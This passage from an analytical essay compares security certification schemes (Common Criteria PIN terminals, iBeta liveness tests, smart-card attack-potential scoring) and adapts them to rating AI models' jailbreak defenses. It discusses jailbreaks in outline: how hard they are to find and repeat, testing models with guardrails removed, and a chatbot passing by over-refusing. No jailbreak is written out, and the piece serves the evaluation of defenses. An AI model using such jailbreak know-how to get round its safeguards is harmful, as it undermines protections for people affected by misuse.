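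The Ingenico terminal had also passed a "Common Criteria" evaluation but had no Common Criteria certificate. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that acted as the national certification body, said the terminal was outside its oversight because it was only "evaluated." APACS, the UK banks' trade association, had approved it on the basis of a secret report by a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ objected to false claims that a product was "Certified," but not to anyone calling it "Common Criteria Evaluated."

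APACS refused to withdraw the terminals. It said tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that few terminals in the UK had been compromised. Drimer and colleagues replied that defendants in two current criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums.

Unlike the Windows profile, Visa's rules were demanding, but terminals that fell far short of them still gained approval. Outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories were careless or lenient, because the reports are secret. Drimer and colleagues also suggest that meeting the rules may have been impossible, since a criminal might slip a thin circuit into the card slot of any cheap terminal, though they hadn't built that attack.

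### Fake faces for $30 and $300

Laboratories already test face-recognition liveness checks, a kind of AI defense, against attackers with stated budgets. These checks determine whether the camera is facing a living person or a photograph, mask or screen. The attacker levels come from iBeta, a private testing laboratory, as VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains. Many vendors attribute them to the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers how to test the software and report the results but doesn't define attacker levels.

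The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, runs its own certification programme. The table compares the two, using Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards* for Level 3 and iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) for the rest.

| Test | Assumed attacker | Share of attacks that may succeed |
|---|---|---|
| iBeta Level 1 | Up to $30 of materials per attack type, such as photographs and paper masks | 0% |
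| iBeta Level 2 | Up to $300 per type, such as latex or resin masks | 1% |
| iBeta Level 3 | No fixed cost limit, up to seven days of preparation per type | Not stated |
| FIDO, lower level | A layman with standard equipment | 15% |
| FIDO, upper level | A proficient attacker with specialised equipment | 7% |

At the lower levels, the two programmes assume similar attackers but set very different pass marks. FIDO's test involves about 150 attempts with each type of attack, so at a 15% limit a product could accept 22 fake faces of one type and still pass, while accepting even one would fail it at iBeta's Level 1.

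A system that blocks every attack in testing may still be vulnerable to the same attacks. In its liveness-only version of Level 1, iBeta makes 900 attempts, 150 with each of six types of attack. If all 150 attempts of one type fail, that type's true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

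iBeta doesn't let clients choose the attacks, and it says the relevant accreditation bodies have approved its methods. It also tells clients that they can't call themselves ISO certified, because the standard sets no pass mark and NIST forbids the claim. Clients can still choose which level to attempt, and they may retry after failing, so a buyer who sees only the final pass can't tell how many attempts it took.

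The assumed attacker has become stronger over time. iBeta introduced Level 3 in 2025, with hyper-realistic masks and lighting tailored to each system. Clients had asked for a harder test, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post. Banks often tell their suppliers which test to pass, and they have reason to want a hard one because fraud can cost them money.

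But a bigger budget doesn't help if the attacker does something the test leaves out. ISO/IEC (2023) covers only attacks that happen in front of the camera or other capture device. That includes playing a deepfake video on a screen held up to a phone, but not using software to replace the camera's signal with the same video. A product could therefore stop every mask at Level 3 and still accept injected video.

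In 2024, the European standards body CEN published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing defenses against injected video and other biometric data. A buyer therefore has to ask about both kinds of test.

### Ross Anderson's case against paid evaluation

Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the terminal study, argued that failures like these come from incentives. His textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* explains that the party that pays for protection often isn't the one that suffers when it fails. The banks approved the terminals, but they routinely accused customers who reported fraud of negligence or even complicity. Drimer and colleagues estimate that the banks saved perhaps $1 per card across 70 million accounts by choosing cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN.

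A company in that position may want an evaluation mainly to show that it took reasonable care. It chooses and pays the laboratory, so it will naturally pick the one that charges least and tests its product most leniently. Laboratories that want the work therefore have a reason to be lenient. National bodies license the laboratories and could punish poor work, but Drimer and colleagues write that these bodies appeared never to have withdrawn a licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system. Anderson and Fuloria warn in *Certification and Evaluation* that certification can easily become "security theatre."

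Customers don't always demand stricter evaluation. Jackson (2007) reports in *The Common Criteria* that US agencies found it fairly easy to evade the general requirement to buy evaluated products. A vendor whose competitors had no certificate might gain nothing from getting one. If its product was also cheaper, the lowest level of evaluation might be enough.

GCHQ replied that a certification body's direct involvement in each evaluation counters any race to the bottom. The Ingenico case can't refute this, because GCHQ wasn't involved in it. But the case supports the complaint that GCHQ let the banking industry use the Common Criteria name without that oversight.

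The three cases fit Anderson's argument to different degrees. With Windows 2000, the problem was the profile, which explains the result without assuming that the laboratory was lenient. The terminals fit much better, but the reports are secret, so leniency can't be distinguished from incompetence. iBeta's clients pay for its tests, yet some asked for a stronger attacker.

Drimer and colleagues proposed rewarding anyone who found a vulnerability in equipment that a laboratory had passed and the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 for a product certified at EAL3 and $100,000 for one at EAL4. The certification bodies would pay, so a laboratory's carelessness would cost its regulator money. AI developers already run bounties, but they pay the rewards and grade the findings themselves.

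### Smart cards at the highest level

Smart cards are the best evidence that evaluation can work when vendors pay for it. Smart card vendors choose and pay their laboratories too, yet many ask for tests against attackers rated High. According to conference slides by Slegers, smart cards account for between 41% and 52% of all Common Criteria certificates, but 92% to 98% of those that specify the toughest level of vulnerability testing.

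The Joint Interpretation Library suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, on top of the initial analysis. Vendors, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers jointly maintain a catalogue of attacks that testers must consider, so no single vendor decides what the attacker can do. The document also encourages laboratories to look for new attacks. The EU has adopted the industry's scoring rules for its own scheme, as ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) explains.

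Smart-card vendors probably accept such strict tests partly because of who their buyers are. Banks and governments buy cards in bulk, employ people who understand the certificates and face high replacement costs if a card fails. They can refuse cards with weaker certificates. Cardholders and small shops had no such power over PIN terminals, and the people whom a chatbot's misuse might harm don't have it either.

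This evidence measures how hard laboratories try to break certified cards, but doesn't show whether criminals break them less often than uncertified ones. In 2017 researchers revealed that Infineon chips, including certified ones, had been generating weak encryption keys, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The published catalogue describes attacks only in outline, and readers have to ask the certification bodies for details, so outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the tests are.

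The industry also has an interest in expensive evaluations, because they keep out cheaper competitors. Eurosmart (2019), which represents smart-card companies, criticised a proposal to test products with fixed checklists. It argued that hackers would find out which tests a product had passed and put all their effort into attacks the tests didn't cover. The argument is sound whatever its motive, and it applies equally to testing AI defenses against a fixed list of jailbreaks.

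### Using these methods for AI models

Scoring the finding and repeating of an attack separately would suit jailbreaks, because copying one takes far less effort than finding it, but the smart-card bands would be a poor fit. Suppose an expert needs more than a month to find a universal jailbreak with an ordinary computer and no inside information. Finding it scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Repeating it takes a layman less than an hour and scores 2, for equipment. The total is 13, which is below even the Basic band. A chatbot with that jailbreak would get no rating, even though an expert needed more than a month to break its safeguards.

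This result assumes that whoever finds the attack shares it with everyone. The Joint Interpretation Library calls this the worst case and notes that rival criminal groups may not share. An AI scheme could score private and published jailbreaks separately, which would also show how much depends on the developer fixing a jailbreak quickly.

The smart-card rules also cover testers with special access. Laboratories sometimes use cards with some protections switched off, much as OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without some guardrails. The tester then scores the attack twice. One score counts the work done, plus points for how hard it would be for an outsider to get such a card. The other estimates how much work the attack would take without such a card. The lower score normally counts. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from dismissing a jailbreak just because the tester had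 help, while still recording how much help the tester had.

A third party to settle disputed scores would have been useful in June 2026, because Amazon's researchers, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have argued over each factor before a body that none of them controlled. Liveness testing also limits false alarms. Unidata says a product at iBeta's Level 2 may wrongly reject at most 15% of genuine users. A similar limit would keep a chatbot from passing by refusing too much.

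Other features of these schemes depend on the product staying the same. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A single tester who started a three-month evaluation of the first model in September would finish after the second was released. A team of three could finish in a month, but that may still be too slow, because Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a jailbreak. A certificate tied to an exact version, like the one for Windows 2000, would either expire with each fix or give the developer a reason to delay fixes.

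EN 17640, a European standard for faster evaluations, estimates the work for each task in advance so that a scheme can fix the total time. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) lists penetration testing and a way to calculate attack potential in its contents. The standard could shorten the wait for a result, but it wouldn't keep that result current as new attacks appear.

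Smart-card certifiers decide when a new attack is "mature." After that, they stop counting points for the time or expertise needed to develop it, so a card that once scored High may score lower when a laboratory reassesses it. AI certifiers would have to make such decisions far more often, since a stronger attacking model can overturn a perfect score, as happened to Gemini 4 Argon. A certifier could require developers to rerun the attacks whenever a stronger attacking model came out, and make each certificate expire after a few weeks.
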